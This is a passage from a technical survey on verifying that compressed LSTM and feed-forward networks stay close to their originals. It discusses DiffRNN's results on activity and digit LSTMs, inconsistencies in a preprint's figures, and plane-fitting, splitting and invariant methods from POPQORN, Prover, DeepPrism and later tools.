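added to its pre-activations. The two networks then have the same weights and differ only in this extra input, so a Lipschitz constant $L$ for changes in $d$ bounds the difference between their outputs. Hamelbeck and Schiffer measure an input change by its total length over the whole sequence. If each $d(t)$ has length at most $p$, the total over $T$ steps can reach $p\sqrt{T}$, and the output bound is $L\,p\sqrt{T}$. For 100 steps, this is ten times as large as for one step with the same $L$. The geometric sum has a fixed limit when $\rho$ is below 1, so for very long sequences it would eventually give the better bound.

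| Source | What it requires | Covers LSTMs? | What a pair with different weights still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terzi and colleagues | bounded inputs and a growth factor below 1 | yes, one layer | the new difference added at each step |
| Yoshihara and colleagues | the same, with tighter state limits | yes, several layers | the new difference added in each layer at each step |
| Miller and Hardt | each step brings states closer by a fixed factor | yes, under stricter weight limits | $L_w$ for the LSTM's weights; the general formula already allows two sets of weights |
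| Hamelbeck and Schiffer | a fixed sequence length; stability if the bound is to stay finite as length grows | no | the extra input $d(t)$, and constraints for gate products |

These bounds and difference intervals are both sound, so at each step a verifier can keep whichever is smaller for each state and continue from there. Intervals can be very tight over the first few steps, when there is little slack for wrapping to amplify, and they show which units differ and in which direction. A stability bound would stop the intervals from growing indefinitely, provided the copy's growth factor is below 1.

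## Trained LSTMs for activity recognition and digits: complete success and complete failure

Mohammadinejad and colleagues ran DiffRNN on trained LSTMs that read between 3 and 14 steps, sequences short enough that even a bound that grows over the sequence might stay useful. Every proof succeeded on the activity-recognition LSTMs, and every proof failed on the digit LSTMs. The two groups differ in more than their task, so it is hard to say why the digit proofs failed.

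### The networks and the test problems

The activity data come from the accelerometers and gyroscopes of smartphones that 30 people wore at the waist while walking, walking upstairs, walking downstairs, sitting, standing and lying down. Each example consists of 561 statistics, such as the maximum, minimum and mean of a signal, normalised to lie between −1 and 1. The network gives one score per activity. The digit data are MNIST, a standard collection of grey-scale images with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and the network gives one score for each of the ten digits.

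The network reads each example in equal pieces, one per step, because neither kind of example is a time series. The 561 statistics form 3 steps of 187 or 11 steps of 51. The 784 pixels form 4, 7 or 14 steps of seven, four or two image rows each. A network labelled 11 × 8 reads 11 steps and has 8 units.

Mohammadinejad and colleagues made each copy by rounding the weights from 32-bit to 16-bit floating-point numbers. This compression is very mild. In the standard 16-bit format, it changes a weight by at most about 1/2048 of its size. The weight 0.4837 from the earlier rounding example becomes 0.48364, a change of about −0.00006, compared with −0.0037 on the 8-bit grid.

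They drew 100 random test inputs and built input regions of two kinds around them:

- Every input may move up or down by 1% of its full range. The range from −1 to 1 is 2 wide, so each input gets an interval of ±0.02.
- Three randomly chosen inputs may take any value in their full range, and all the others stay fixed.

The first kind makes every step slightly uncertain. In the second kind, the three free inputs occur in at most three steps, and the original network's values are known exactly before the first of those steps. A 14-step network may therefore have only a few steps over which uncertainty can build up.

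Each problem covers one region around one example. If 100 random examples all pass, we can be 95% confident that at least 97% of similar examples would pass. This is a statistical estimate of the method's success rate and doesn't guarantee that any particular unchecked example would pass.

### The results

This table gives the number of problems, out of 100, that each tool proved for the recurrent networks:

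| Network (steps × units) | Data | ε | DiffRNN, all inputs ±1% | DiffRNN, three free inputs | POPQORN, all inputs ±1% | POPQORN, three free inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM 3 × 32 | activity | 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM 3 × 64 | activity | 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| LSTM 11 × 8 | activity | 0.1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple 3 × 32 | activity | 2 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 99 |
| Simple 3 × 128 | activity | 2 | 100 | 100 | 74 | 98 |
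| Simple 11 × 8 | activity | 2 | 100 | 98 | 62 | 85 |
| Simple 4 × 128 | digits | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 54 |
| Simple 7 × 32 | digits | 1 | 57 | 100 | 0 | 15 |
| Simple 14 × 8 | digits | 1 | 50 | 95 | 15 | 57 |

DiffRNN proved all 600 problems for the activity LSTMs. For simple recurrent networks, it proved 598 of 600 on activities and 502 of 600 on digits. Mohammadinejad and colleagues also tried digit LSTMs of sizes 4 × 128, 7 × 32 and 14 × 8, but neither DiffRNN nor POPQORN proved any of those problems. They don't state which ε they used for these LSTMs, except that POPQORN's bounds were too loose for any ε up to 20. A bound of 20 is almost uninformative on the usual scale of digit scores.

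The count alone understates the activity LSTM result, because its ε is 20 times smaller than the one for simple networks on the same data. Under the 2ε condition, a simple network's top score must exceed the next-highest score by more than 4 to guarantee that its copy chooses the same activity.

The small ε also contributes to POPQORN's zero. If POPQORN encloses a score in a range 1 unit wide, subtracting two such ranges can't give a bound of 0.1. By contrast, its usual task, as *POPQORN* describes it, is to search for the largest input change at which the lower bound on the correct class's score stays above the upper bounds on the other scores. Ranges several units wide are fine for that if the correct class leads by enough. The experiments don't include results for the activity LSTMs at ε = 1 or 2, which would have shown how far behind POPQORN is.

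The size of ε also gives some evidence about how often DiffRNN widened a bound by 0.01, as it does when dReal rejects one. Suppose both ends of every hidden-state difference needed one widening at the last step. Each of those intervals would then be at least 0.02 wide, and the output interval would be at least 0.02 times the sum of the absolute output weights. To fit between −0.1 and 0.1, that sum could be at most 10. Since hidden values lie between −1 and 1, no score could then vary by more than 20 over all possible inputs, but activity scores typically vary by 40, from −20 to 20. So either many of the last bounds passed without widening, or the scores of these LSTMs varied less than is typical, and we could find out which by counting the widenings.

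The experiments also covered feed-forward networks, a simpler setting for checking the method. The baseline was CROWN, which verifies a single feed-forward network. On digits with ε = 1, DiffRNN proved all 600 problems, compared with 224 for CROWN. On activities with ε = 2, it proved 591 of 600, compared with 282 for CROWN.

### Totals and running times that don't add up

All these figures come from the July 2020 preprint, a year before the conference version, and some of its totals conflict. The rows of its tables add up to 2,891 proved problems out of 3,000, which leaves 109. In the text, Mohammadinejad and colleagues report 2,887 proved and 123 "unknown", which add up to 3,010. The 123 could be a mistake for 113, which would bring the total to 3,000, but the text would still disagree with the tables.

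For POPQORN on the digit problems with simple networks, the table rows add up to 141, but the text gives 156. The same difference of 15 appears in the combined total for CROWN and POPQORN, which is 1,140 in the text and 1,125 in the tables. These discrepancies don't affect the comparison between the tools, but the last digits of the totals aren't reliable. The success rate of 96% (2,887 out of 3,000) leaves out the three digit LSTMs, on which the method failed completely.

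The running times are a more serious problem. The preprint's table lists average verification times for the activity LSTMs, but DiffRNN's range from 11,820 to 34,766 seconds (3.3 to 9.7 hours), and the timeout was 30 minutes per problem. The figures are much more plausible as totals for 100 problems each, though nothing in the preprint confirms this. If they are totals, a DiffRNN run took between 118 and 348 seconds on average, well within the timeout, and the 1,200 runs of the two tools took about three days on the one laptop that Mohammadinejad and colleagues describe. If they were averages, the runs would have taken about 306 days.

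Mohammadinejad and colleagues describe DiffRNN as 60% faster than POPQORN on average. The 18 speedups in their tables for recurrent networks do average about 1.57, but nearly all of the gain comes from simple networks. For LSTMs the average is 1.08, and POPQORN was faster on the 3 × 64 network. DiffRNN runs POPQORN's computation only on the original network, while the baseline runs it on both networks joined together. For simple networks the speedup is often close to 2, as we would expect if that computation takes up most of the time. For LSTMs, DiffRNN's searches and calls to dReal take up most of the time saved.

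### Can loosening intervals explain the failure?

Mohammadinejad and colleagues attribute the failure on digits to the loosening of the difference intervals, which begins after two steps for the reasons given in the previous section. Wider intervals also slow dReal down, because it has to rule out violations over a larger region. If the ranges of all three remaining variables double, the region's volume grows eightfold, and dReal may need many more small boxes to cover it.

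Step count alone can't explain these results, because the activity LSTM with 11 steps succeeded and the digit LSTM with 4 steps failed. Width alone doesn't explain them either. Of the networks with 32 units, the 3 × 32 activity LSTM succeeded and the 7 × 32 digit LSTM failed. The closest match in the experiments is between the 11 × 8 activity LSTM and the 14 × 8 digit LSTM, which have the same width and almost the same number of inputs per step, 51 and 56. The activity LSTM passed on all 200 problems, and the digit LSTM failed on every problem.

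Three extra steps might be enough to cause this if the bounds grew by a factor of about 2.2 per step, which would take a bound from below 0.1 to above 1. Interval bounds could grow that fast, but the two LSTMs also have different weights, because they learned different tasks from different data. Mohammadinejad and colleagues never vary one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

The results for simple recurrent networks help narrow down the cause of the failure. DiffRNN proved all 200 problems for the simple 4 × 128 digit network with ε = 1, so neither digits nor 128 units over 4 steps are enough to make the method fail. The LSTM of the same size adds gates, products and a cell state, and requires the numerical search and dReal, which simple networks don't need. But when every input could move, DiffRNN also failed on almost half of the problems for the simple digit networks with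 7 and 14 steps, while it proved all of them for the 11-step activity network. Part of that gap comes from ε, which was 1 for digits and 2 for activities. Still, the digit problems seem harder for both kinds of network, and the LSTM's products add to the difficulty.

One possible explanation for DiffRNN's failure on digits is that the ranges it takes from POPQORN for the original network's values may be too loose. POPQORN failed at every ε up to 20, which suggests that it could not confine the digit LSTM's scores to a range much narrower than 20, even when each pixel changed by only 0.02. If the ranges inside the network were similarly loose, they would widen the difference intervals even if the differences themselves were tiny. POPQORN's results on simple networks also support this explanation. With every input changing by 1%, it proved 196 of 300 activity problems and 15 of 300 digit problems,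 though again with different values of ε.

Computing time is another candidate. The earlier count of six searches per memory entry and step gives the number of searches in each problem. Assuming that the reported times are totals for 100 problems, we can estimate the time per search when every input moves by 1%:

| Activity LSTM | Searches per problem | Seconds per problem | Seconds per search |
|---|---|---|---|
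| 3 × 32 | 576 | 155 | 0.27 |
| 3 × 64 | 1,152 | 236 | 0.20 |
| 11 × 8 | 528 | 348 | 0.66 |

The times in the last column cover everything DiffRNN does, not only the search and the solver. The 11-step network took about three times as long per search as the 3-step ones, which fits the claim that dReal slows down as the intervals widen. But POPQORN, which computes no difference intervals, also took 1.9 times as long on the 11 × 8 network as on the 3 × 64 one, so at least some of the extra time probably comes from analysing a longer sequence.

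The 4 × 128 digit LSTM needs 3,072 searches per problem. At 0.66 seconds each, they would take about 2,000 seconds, which is longer than the 1,800-second timeout. This network could therefore have failed just because it was too big for the time allowed, even if its intervals were no looser than those of a network that succeeded. The same estimate gives 885 seconds for the 7 × 32 network and 440 for the 14 × 8 network, so for those two, either the solver must have become much slower or the final intervals were too wide.

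The preprint doesn't separate runs that timed out from runs that finished with a bound above ε. A faster machine or a longer timeout would help with the first, but the second requires a better analysis. The preprint also gives no final difference intervals for the digit LSTMs. A graph of the interval widths after each step would have been more informative than the count of zero.

Mohammadinejad and colleagues say DiffRNN is limited to networks with one layer and up to 20 steps. They attribute this to interval bounds that loosen with every step and layer, and to the extra difficulty of handling two networks at once, which turns POPQORN's two-variable problems into four-variable ones. But the longest sequence in their tables has 14 steps, and the longest with a successful proof for an LSTM has 11, in a network with only 8 units.

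To find the cause, one would train LSTMs on a single dataset and vary the sequence length and the number of units separately. For instance, one could use 8 units over 4, 7 and 14 steps of the digit images, then 8, 32 and 128 units over 4 steps. All runs would need the same ε and enough time to finish. One should also train each network several times from different random starting weights, since two LSTMs of the same size can amplify differences by very different amounts.

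### Real differences or slack on the digits

None of this shows whether the claims about the digit LSTMs were true. Mohammadinejad and colleagues don't report the largest output difference they could find by running the two networks on sequences from the input regions, which would have shown how loose the bounds might be.

A rough estimate suggests that the true differences were small. It assumes that the weights of the 4 × 128 digit LSTM are around 0.1, the pixels are close to −1 or 1, and the rounding errors are random. Rounding the weights on 196 pixels then typically shifts a pre-activation by about 0.00025. If the 128 hidden values shift by no more than that, in random directions, and the output weights are also around 0.1, a score changes by about 0.0003. To reach 1, that change would have to grow by a factor of about 15 at each of the three remaining steps. By comparison, the least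 stable music models that Miller and Hardt trained had a one-step factor of about 3.5.

So the digit claims with ε = 1 were probably true, and DiffRNN probably failed because its bounds were too loose or too slow to compute. This is only an estimate based on assumed weights. Running the two networks on a few thousand sequences would have given a measurement instead.

The successful proofs also omit the margin. For the activity LSTMs, we know that every difference interval fitted between −0.1 and 0.1, but not by how much. The intervals could have been ±0.09, which would fail after a slightly larger change to the weights, or ±0.01, which would leave a large margin. DiffRNN computes the interval before comparing it with ε, so the smallest provable ε for each problem could have been reported without extra computation.

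### Other changes, other arithmetic and real sequences

All the successful proofs concern 16-bit weights, and cruder compression changes the weights far more. Rounding to the 8-bit grid from the earlier example can move a weight by up to 0.005. For weights between 0.25 and 0.5, 16-bit rounding moves them by at most about 0.00012, 41 times less. As long as the output differences stay small, they grow roughly in proportion to the weight changes. A network that passes at 16 bits with ε = 0.1 could therefore need an ε of several units at 8 bits, unless its 16-bit bounds were well below 0.1.

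Pruning removes 100% of a weight, at least 2,000 times as much as 16-bit rounding can, although it usually targets small weights. Some evidence suggests that pruning also affects verification differently from quantization. *MUC-G4* (2025) tries to reuse the proof for an original ReLU network when verifying a compressed copy. Much of the proof remained valid for quantized copies, which suggests that mostly the same neurons stayed active. Pruned copies also kept an acceptable share, but pruning could make the neurons behave less similarly, and searching for a new proof then took more work. These networks were not LSTMs, but DiffRNN also relies on matched neurons staying close in value.

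The experiments also leave out rounding during the computation. If a device stores an LSTM's weights in 16 bits and also multiplies in 16 bits, rounding a weight changes its product with an input by up to 1/2048 of the product's size, and rounding the product can change it by about the same amount again. So the error the proof leaves out can be as large as the error it covers, even before the device rounds the sums, gates and states. Hardware that adds up the products in 32 bits avoids much of this extra error.

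For feed-forward networks, *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) calls the assumption of exact arithmetic unrealistic and cites earlier work on the severe consequences of making it. Debbas and colleagues' bounds for feed-forward ReLU networks account for both rounding and clamping, which cuts off values outside the representable range. A comparable analysis of an LSTM would have to add a new rounding error at every step, in the same place as the error from the changed weights.

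Finally, the experiments don't use sequential data. The 561 activity statistics have no order in time, because each one summarises a stretch of the recording. Cutting them into 11 groups gives the LSTM 11 steps to process, but step 5 didn't happen later than step 4. An LSTM trained on such input is unlikely to learn the timing patterns that one trained on a raw sensor signal would need, so its gates may behave quite differently.

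The regions are artificial for a related reason. If someone's phone shifts slightly, the raw signal changes, and many of the 561 statistics change together. The boxes instead let each statistic vary independently, and with three free inputs they can include a maximum that is lower than the minimum of the same signal. These extra combinations don't make a proof wrong, but they make the claim harder to prove without making it more useful. A real disturbance may also push some statistics outside the ±0.02 box.

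By 2020, more natural tests existed for single networks. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) verifies the robustness of LSTMs that classify spoken digits and of a motion-sensor classifier with four LSTM layers of 256 units. For speech, it defines the input regions by a disturbance of the raw sound, measured in decibels, and follows that disturbance through the preprocessing into the network. A differential test could use the same regions and give every frame to both the original and the rounded LSTM. The speech recordings yield 14.7 frames on average, about as many as the longest sequences in DiffRNN's experiments, but the speech network has two LSTM layers, one more than DiffRNN can handle.

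## Newer verifiers for one recurrent network, applied to a pair

One possible cause of DiffRNN's failure on the digit LSTMs is that POPQORN supplied loose ranges for the original network. Later verifiers for a single recurrent network compute tighter bounds in less time. They might make a differential analysis unnecessary if one of them could tightly bound the output of the merged network, which computes $f'(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x})$.

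POPQORN failed at this even when the two networks were identical. Whether its successors would do better depends mainly on how they bound the products of gates and states.

### POPQORN's planes for products

The graphs of the gate products $\sigma(v)\,z$ and $\sigma(v)\tanh(z)$ are curved surfaces over a rectangle of values for $v$ and $z$, so a pair of lines can't enclose them. *POPQORN* encloses each surface between two planes:

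$$\alpha_L v + \beta_L z + \gamma_L \;\le\; \sigma(v)\,z \;\le\; \alpha_U v + \beta_U z + \gamma_U.$$

In the single-step example, the forget gate's pre-activation $v$ is in $[0, 1]$ and the old cell state $z$ is in $[-0.5, 0.5]$. One valid pair of planes is $0.616z \pm 0.058$. POPQORN finds such planes by gradient descent, separately for every product in the network.

POPQORN then works backwards from an output score. To bound the score from above, it replaces each hidden value with its upper plane if the output weight is positive and its lower plane if the weight is negative. The result is linear in the output gate's pre-activation and the cell state. The cell state is a sum of two more products, so POPQORN replaces these with planes too, and continues back to the first step. This leaves a linear expression in the inputs. Its maximum over a box is its value at the centre plus, for each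 input, the absolute value of that input's coefficient times the distance the input may move from the centre.

POPQORN needs a range for every $v$ and $z$ before it can choose the planes, and it gets these ranges by doing the same calculation for each earlier state. A loose range at one step therefore leads to loose planes, which lead to a looser range at the next step.

The results on digit LSTMs with 32 units fit this explanation. The table gives the average pixel change up to which POPQORN could guarantee the class, and the average change with which an attack (a search for a small misleading change) altered it:

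| Steps | Certified change | Change found by the attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

For each image, the smallest change that alters the class lies between the certified change and the one the attack needs. From 4 to 14 steps, the certified change halves, while the change the attack needs grows slightly. So longer sequences seem to loosen the certified bounds rather than make the networks more fragile, although a better attack might have found smaller changes. The computation is also slow. On 16 GPUs, 1,000 examples took about four hours for 4-step LSTMs and a day for 14-step ones.

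### Fitting better planes

*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* introduced Prover, which replaces POPQORN's gradient descent with a small linear programme. Prover samples 100 points in the rectangle and finds the plane that stays below the surface at all of them with the smallest total gap. The plane may still rise above the surface between these points, so Prover computes the largest violation and shifts the plane down by that amount. It finds upper planes in the same way.

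Prover can compute the shift without a numerical search because the largest violation can only occur at a corner, at a stationary point on an edge, or at an interior point where both partial derivatives are zero. It finds these points by solving polynomial equations, and for $\sigma(v)\,z$ it can rule out the interior. DiffRNN needs a numerical search and dReal for a similar problem.

Prover's other improvement is to choose planes according to the claim being proved. In the forget-gate example, the upper plane $0.616z + 0.058$ has the same height at the centre as a second valid plane, approximately $0.731z + 0.116(1-v)$. The second is lower where $v$ is close to 1 and higher where $v$ is close to 0, so the better choice depends on which inputs could make the proof fail. Prover fits five planes to each side of the surface, one from points in the whole rectangle and four from points in triangles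 cut along its diagonals. A weighted average of valid planes is also valid, so Prover can adjust the weights by gradient descent until the final bound is good enough.

A worked example in the Prover paper resembles a merged pair because it bounds the difference between two hidden values that depend on the same input. Mixing the planes raises the lower bound on this difference from −0.11 to 0.01, which proves that one value is always larger. However, the printed planes can't all be valid, because the lower plane $0.04o + 0.46c + 0.01$ equals 0.05 at $o = 1$, $c = 0$, where the product $\sigma(o)\tanh(c)$ is 0. The conclusion is still true, since the real difference never falls below about 0.10, but the example doesn't show how much mixing improves the bound.

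On a 7-step digit LSTM with 32 units, POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image to analyse changes in the first slice. Prover took 65 seconds with single planes and 348 with mixing, and both versions certified larger changes than POPQORN, though this comparison used only ten images. When every pixel could change by 0.01, Prover with mixing certified 91% of images for a 4-step LSTM with 32 units. Increasing the width to 128 units did not lower that rate (it was 95%), but increasing the length to 7 steps with 32 units lowered it to 63%.

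Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, fit the upper and lower planes together instead of one at a time. The two planes and the four sides of the rectangle enclose a solid, a prism with sloping ends. Its volume is the area of the rectangle times the gap between the planes at the centre. Their tool, DeepPrism, minimises a weighted sum of this gap and a measure of the planes' slope, which stands in for the solid's surface area:

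$$0.674 \times (\text{gap at the centre}) + 0.326 \times (\text{sum of corner deviations}).$$

A corner deviation is how far a plane's height at one corner differs from its height at the centre, and each plane has four. Lin and colleagues found the weight 0.674 by trying values in steps of 0.001 and keeping the one with the best average certification result. This table shows the percentage of digit images that each tool certified with single planes, when every pixel could change by 0.012:

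| Steps × units | LSTM layers | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 32 | 1 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 × 32 | 2 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 × 32 | 3 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 × 64 | 1 | 81 | 88 |
| 4 × 128 | 1 | 86 | 93 |
| 7 × 32 | 1 | 14 | 53 |

Both tools took between 1.5 and 6.2 seconds per image. The improvement was much smaller for speech. For example, the rate rose from 86% to 88% on spoken digits with a disturbance of −90 decibels. The improvement also nearly disappeared when both tools mixed several planes, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the gradient descent making up for worse starting planes.

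Fitting planes on more pieces of the rectangle helped more in that setting. For the two-layer 4 × 32 LSTM and a pixel change of 0.017, replacing four triangles with 16 smaller rectangles raised the rate from 45% to 76% and the time from 20 to 38 seconds. For the one-layer LSTM of the same size, the rate stayed at 38%.

### Why better planes don't solve the problem for a pair

Suppose we join two identical copies of the forget gate from the example. The upper plane for one copy minus the lower plane for the other is

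$$(0.616z + 0.058) - (0.616z - 0.058) = 0.116.$$

The terms in $z$ cancel, but the gap between the planes remains, as it did with the lines for $\tanh$. No other choice of planes can reduce it. The product is −0.25 at the corner $v = 0$, $z = -0.5$ and 0.366 at the opposite corner. A plane that is at least as high as the surface at both corners must be at least 0.058 high halfway between them, where the product is 0. Because of the other two corners, every lower plane must be at or below −0.058 at the same point. Mixing planes doesn't help, because the mixture is another plane. Any convex shape around the surface has the same gap.

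With changed weights, we can compare this with the earlier results for the forget part. As before, the copy's pre-activation is higher by up to 0.02 and its old cell state differs by up to 0.01 either way. We give the merged analysis the advantage of knowing that the two cell states stay this close, and use planes with the smallest possible gap at the centre:

| Method | Bound on the difference |
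|---|---|
| Separate ranges | ±0.740 |
| Merged network with these planes | ±0.125 |
| Direct difference, before any widening | ±0.0093 |

The merged network gives a bound of 0.125, about six times tighter than separate ranges and 13 times looser than the direct method. About 0.118 of that bound is the gap between the planes, which would remain even if the weight change were a thousand times smaller. For mild compression, such as 16-bit rounding, the gap could easily be far larger than the real difference between the outputs.

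DeepPrism's formula could loosen the bound for a pair. It penalises slope so heavily that, in this example, the flat planes $\pm 0.366$ score 0.49 and the sloped planes $0.616z \pm 0.058$ score 0.88, where lower is better. The flat planes only give the product's range. They have no terms in $z$ to cancel, so using them raises the bound for two identical gates from 0.116 to 0.73. The implementation may scale the terms differently from the printed formula, but anyone who uses it on a merged pair should probably choose the weight again.

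### Splitting the ranges

If planes are too loose over a large rectangle, a verifier can cut the rectangle into pieces and prove the claim on each. This method, called branch and bound, computes a bound, splits one range if the bound isn't good enough, and repeats on both parts. The gap between the planes shrinks with the area of the piece, so enough splitting can nearly eliminate it. But reducing the gap from 0.116 to 0.001 for this one product takes at least 116 pieces, and a 32-unit LSTM has 96 products at almost every step.

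The verifier therefore has to choose its splits carefully. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GenBaB, a framework for choosing splits on functions other than ReLU. GenBaB uses the existing linear bounds to estimate, with little computation, how much each candidate split would improve the final bound. A ReLU has an obvious cutting point at 0, where its two straight pieces meet, but a curved function has none, so GenBaB optimises the cutting points in advance and stores them in a lookup table.

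GenBaB is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the international neural network verification competition in 2023 and 2024. Shi and colleagues also apply GenBaB to calculations that go beyond ordinary networks, such as a problem in planning power grid operation. Because GenBaB accepts general computation graphs, it could in principle take a merged pair of LSTMs as input.

Splitting is harder in a merged pair. The identical twins from before both compute $\tanh(u)$ for the same $u$ in $[-1, 1]$. Without a split, the lines bound their difference by 0.118. After a split at 0, the lines over $[0, 1]$ are $0.762u$ and $0.762u + 0.082$, and those over $[-1, 0]$ mirror them. If both twins are in the same half, the bound falls to 0.082.

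But a verifier that splits each twin separately also has to consider the case where one has $u \ge 0$ and the other has $u \le 0$, which is possible only at $u = 0$. If the verifier doesn't connect both conditions to the shared $u$, it adds the two gaps and gets 0.164, which is worse than with no split. One remedy is to split on the difference between matched neurons, as some newer methods for feed-forward networks do.

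### Why early steps are worth splitting

*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) adds the time step to this choice. Its method starts with POPQORN's bounds. If these fail to prove the claim, it ranks the neurons whose pre-activation range includes 0 by an estimate of how much each contributes to the original class's score. It keeps the top five and first splits the one at the earliest time step. For each half, it then recomputes the bounds for all later steps. The claim must be proved for both halves, and the method splits again if either fails.

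A split at step 1 can affect every later step because each state feeds into the next. Suppose the analysis multiplies slack by 1.2 per step over ten steps. Removing 0.01 of slack at step 1 then lowers the final bound by $0.01 \times 1.2^9 \approx 0.052$, while removing it at step 10 lowers the bound by only 0.01. With a factor of 0.8, removing it at step 1 would lower the bound by only 0.0013. A narrower range at step 1 also narrows the ranges at later steps, so the linear bounds there fit the curves much more closely. The fixed factor does not account for this second benefit.

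Experiments that change one part of a sequence at a time support the idea that early steps matter more. On digit images, Prover and POPQORN both certified smaller changes in early slices than in late ones. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* attributes this to slack from early slices passing through more steps. POPQORN also certified smaller changes for early points in sequences of pen movements, which the POPQORN paper attributes to early points having more influence on the shape of the digit. Both effects are probably present, but only slack is a reason to split, because splitting cannot reduce the network's real sensitivity to early steps.

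Running time depends mainly on the number of subproblems. Each further round of splitting can double that number, so $k$ rounds can produce $2^k$ subproblems. One round per time step would give 128 subproblems for 7 steps and 16,384 for 14 steps. A 32-unit LSTM has 896 pre-activations over 7 steps, and a merged pair has twice as many, so splitting all of them is infeasible. Lin and Hong allow at most 31 splits, enough for five full rounds. On a longer sequence, the same 31 splits remove a smaller share of the slack.

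The tests mostly used simple recurrent networks, on images cut into 8 to 32 steps and pen movements of 30 to 45 steps. For a network with 16 $\tanh$ units, splitting completed 35 of 50 failed image proofs at 8 steps and 16 of 50 at 32 steps. For a network with 128 $\tanh$ units, it completed 1 of 50 failed proofs on 45-step pen movements.

They also tested small LSTMs with 4, 8, 16 and 32 units on 50 digit images each. For these they place the cut where it leaves the smallest area between the upper and lower lines, which need not be at 0. The totals over the four sizes are:

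| Steps | Failed without splitting (of 200) | Proved after splitting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 127 | 70 | 55% |
| 2 | 176 | 112 | 64% |
| 4 | 200 | 89 | 45% |
| 7 | 200 | 42 | 21% |

These shares make the method look stronger than it is. Lin and Hong increase the allowed input change in steps of 0.001 until POPQORN's bounds fail, then try splitting only at that value. A success may therefore mean that the certified change grew by just 0.001. Splitting always took longer than computing the bounds alone. In simple networks, it took more time with $\tanh$ than with ReLU, because each half of a split $\tanh$ needs new bounding lines, whereas a split ReLU is exact.

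A fixed number of splits probably wouldn't be enough for two LSTMs over 14 steps. The merged pair starts with slack in its bounds from every gate product in both networks, and the benefit of splitting had already fallen sharply by step 7 on a single network.

### Proving one bound for every step

All of these methods write out the sequence step by step. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoid this by looking for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every step. The verifier can then analyze a network without recurrence and no longer needs to represent the sequence. Their prototype performed orders of magnitude better than the best method at the time.

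An invariant for a pair could say that the difference between the two hidden states never exceeds some value $r$. It holds at the start, where the difference is 0. We then need to show that if the difference is at most $r$ before a step, it is at most $r$ afterwards. With the growth factor $\rho$ and the new difference $\eta$ from before, this means

$$\rho r + \eta \le r, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r \ge \frac{\eta}{1-\rho} \quad \text{for } \rho < 1.$$

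For $\rho = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.001$, $r = 0.02$ works because the next difference is at most 0.019, but $r = 0.005$ fails because the next difference could be 0.0055. A search by repeated halving would converge to 0.01, the same limit as in the stability argument. If $\rho$ is 1 or more, no such $r$ exists, and the only option is a proof for a fixed number of steps.

According to *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, the method of Jacoby and colleagues searches for its invariants in a similar way, but works only for simple recurrent networks, not LSTMs. For an LSTM pair, the invariant would have to limit the cell-state and hidden-state differences together, as the two-number stability condition does. A verifier could then check one step of both networks instead of 14, but it would have to cover every state the networks might reach.

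### How to use these tools on two LSTMs

The experiments in the papers on POPQORN, Prover, DeepPrism and Lin and Hong's method test only the robustness of single networks. The case against merged networks therefore comes from POPQORN's failures in the DiffRNN experiments and from the gap between the planes, rather than from a direct test of the newer tools.

Such a test would probably take about two and a half minutes per problem, compared with DiffRNN's timeout of 30 minutes. Prover took 32 seconds per image for the 7-step digit LSTM with 32 units. A merged pair has twice as many units, and Prover's time grew roughly in proportion to their number. The pair also requires 20 bounds, an upper and a lower one for each of ten scores, instead of the nine comparisons that establish a class. Even loose bounds might be enough for a moderate ε such as 1.

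A safer use of the newer verifiers is to replace POPQORN inside DiffRNN, where they would supply the ranges for the original network. In the forget-gate example, halving the range of the old cell state to ±0.25 lowers the direct bound only from 0.0093 to 0.0083, because most of the bound comes from the difference already in memory. Tighter ranges help more when a loose analysis overestimates the cell state. In the earlier one-unit LSTM, a tighter limit on the cell state lowered the growth factor from 1.28 to 1.08, so an early error is multiplied by about 3 over 14 steps instead of about 32. Faster range computations would also leave more of the time limit for DiffRNN's own searches.

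The larger change would be to enclose the difference $\sigma(x')\,y' - \sigma(x)\,y$ directly between planes, written as linear expressions in the earlier differences and the shared input, instead of enclosing each product separately. Prover's method of sampling points, fitting a plane and shifting it could be a starting point, although the shift is harder to compute because the difference has four variables instead of two.

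The artificial example in which the two parts of the cell state nearly cancel shows what this could gain. There, one pre-activation differs by $d = 0.02u$ and the other by $-0.02u$, for the same input $u$ in $[-1, 1]$. Linear bounds on the two parts are

$$0.121d \pm 0.00008 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -0.121d \pm 0.00008.$$

When we add them, the terms in $d$ cancel and leave $\pm 0.00016$. DiffRNN's separate intervals give $\pm 0.0050$, which is about 30 times as wide. The true difference is at most 0.000012.

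## Pruned and quantized feed-forward networks: newer ways to track a difference

Feed-forward networks have no memory and pass each input through a series of layers once. Verifiers for pairs of these networks already express the differences between them in terms of their shared input.

Two tools from 2020, ReluDiff and its successor NeuroDiff, started this line of work. As Teuber and colleagues describe them, both analyze the two networks together, layer by layer, and bound the difference at each layer from above and below by linear functions of the input. NeuroDiff uses finer approximations and outperforms ReluDiff. Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, replaces the pairs of linear functions with sets called zonotopes.

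### Differential zonotopes on a small network

A zonotope describes each value by a linear expression in a list of shared variables, all between −1 and 1:

$$c + g_1 s_1 + g_2 s_2 + \dots + g_n s_n.$$

Its range is $c$ plus or minus the sum of the absolute coefficients. If $s_1$ appears in two values, it must be the same in both, so the analysis tracks how the two values depend on each other.

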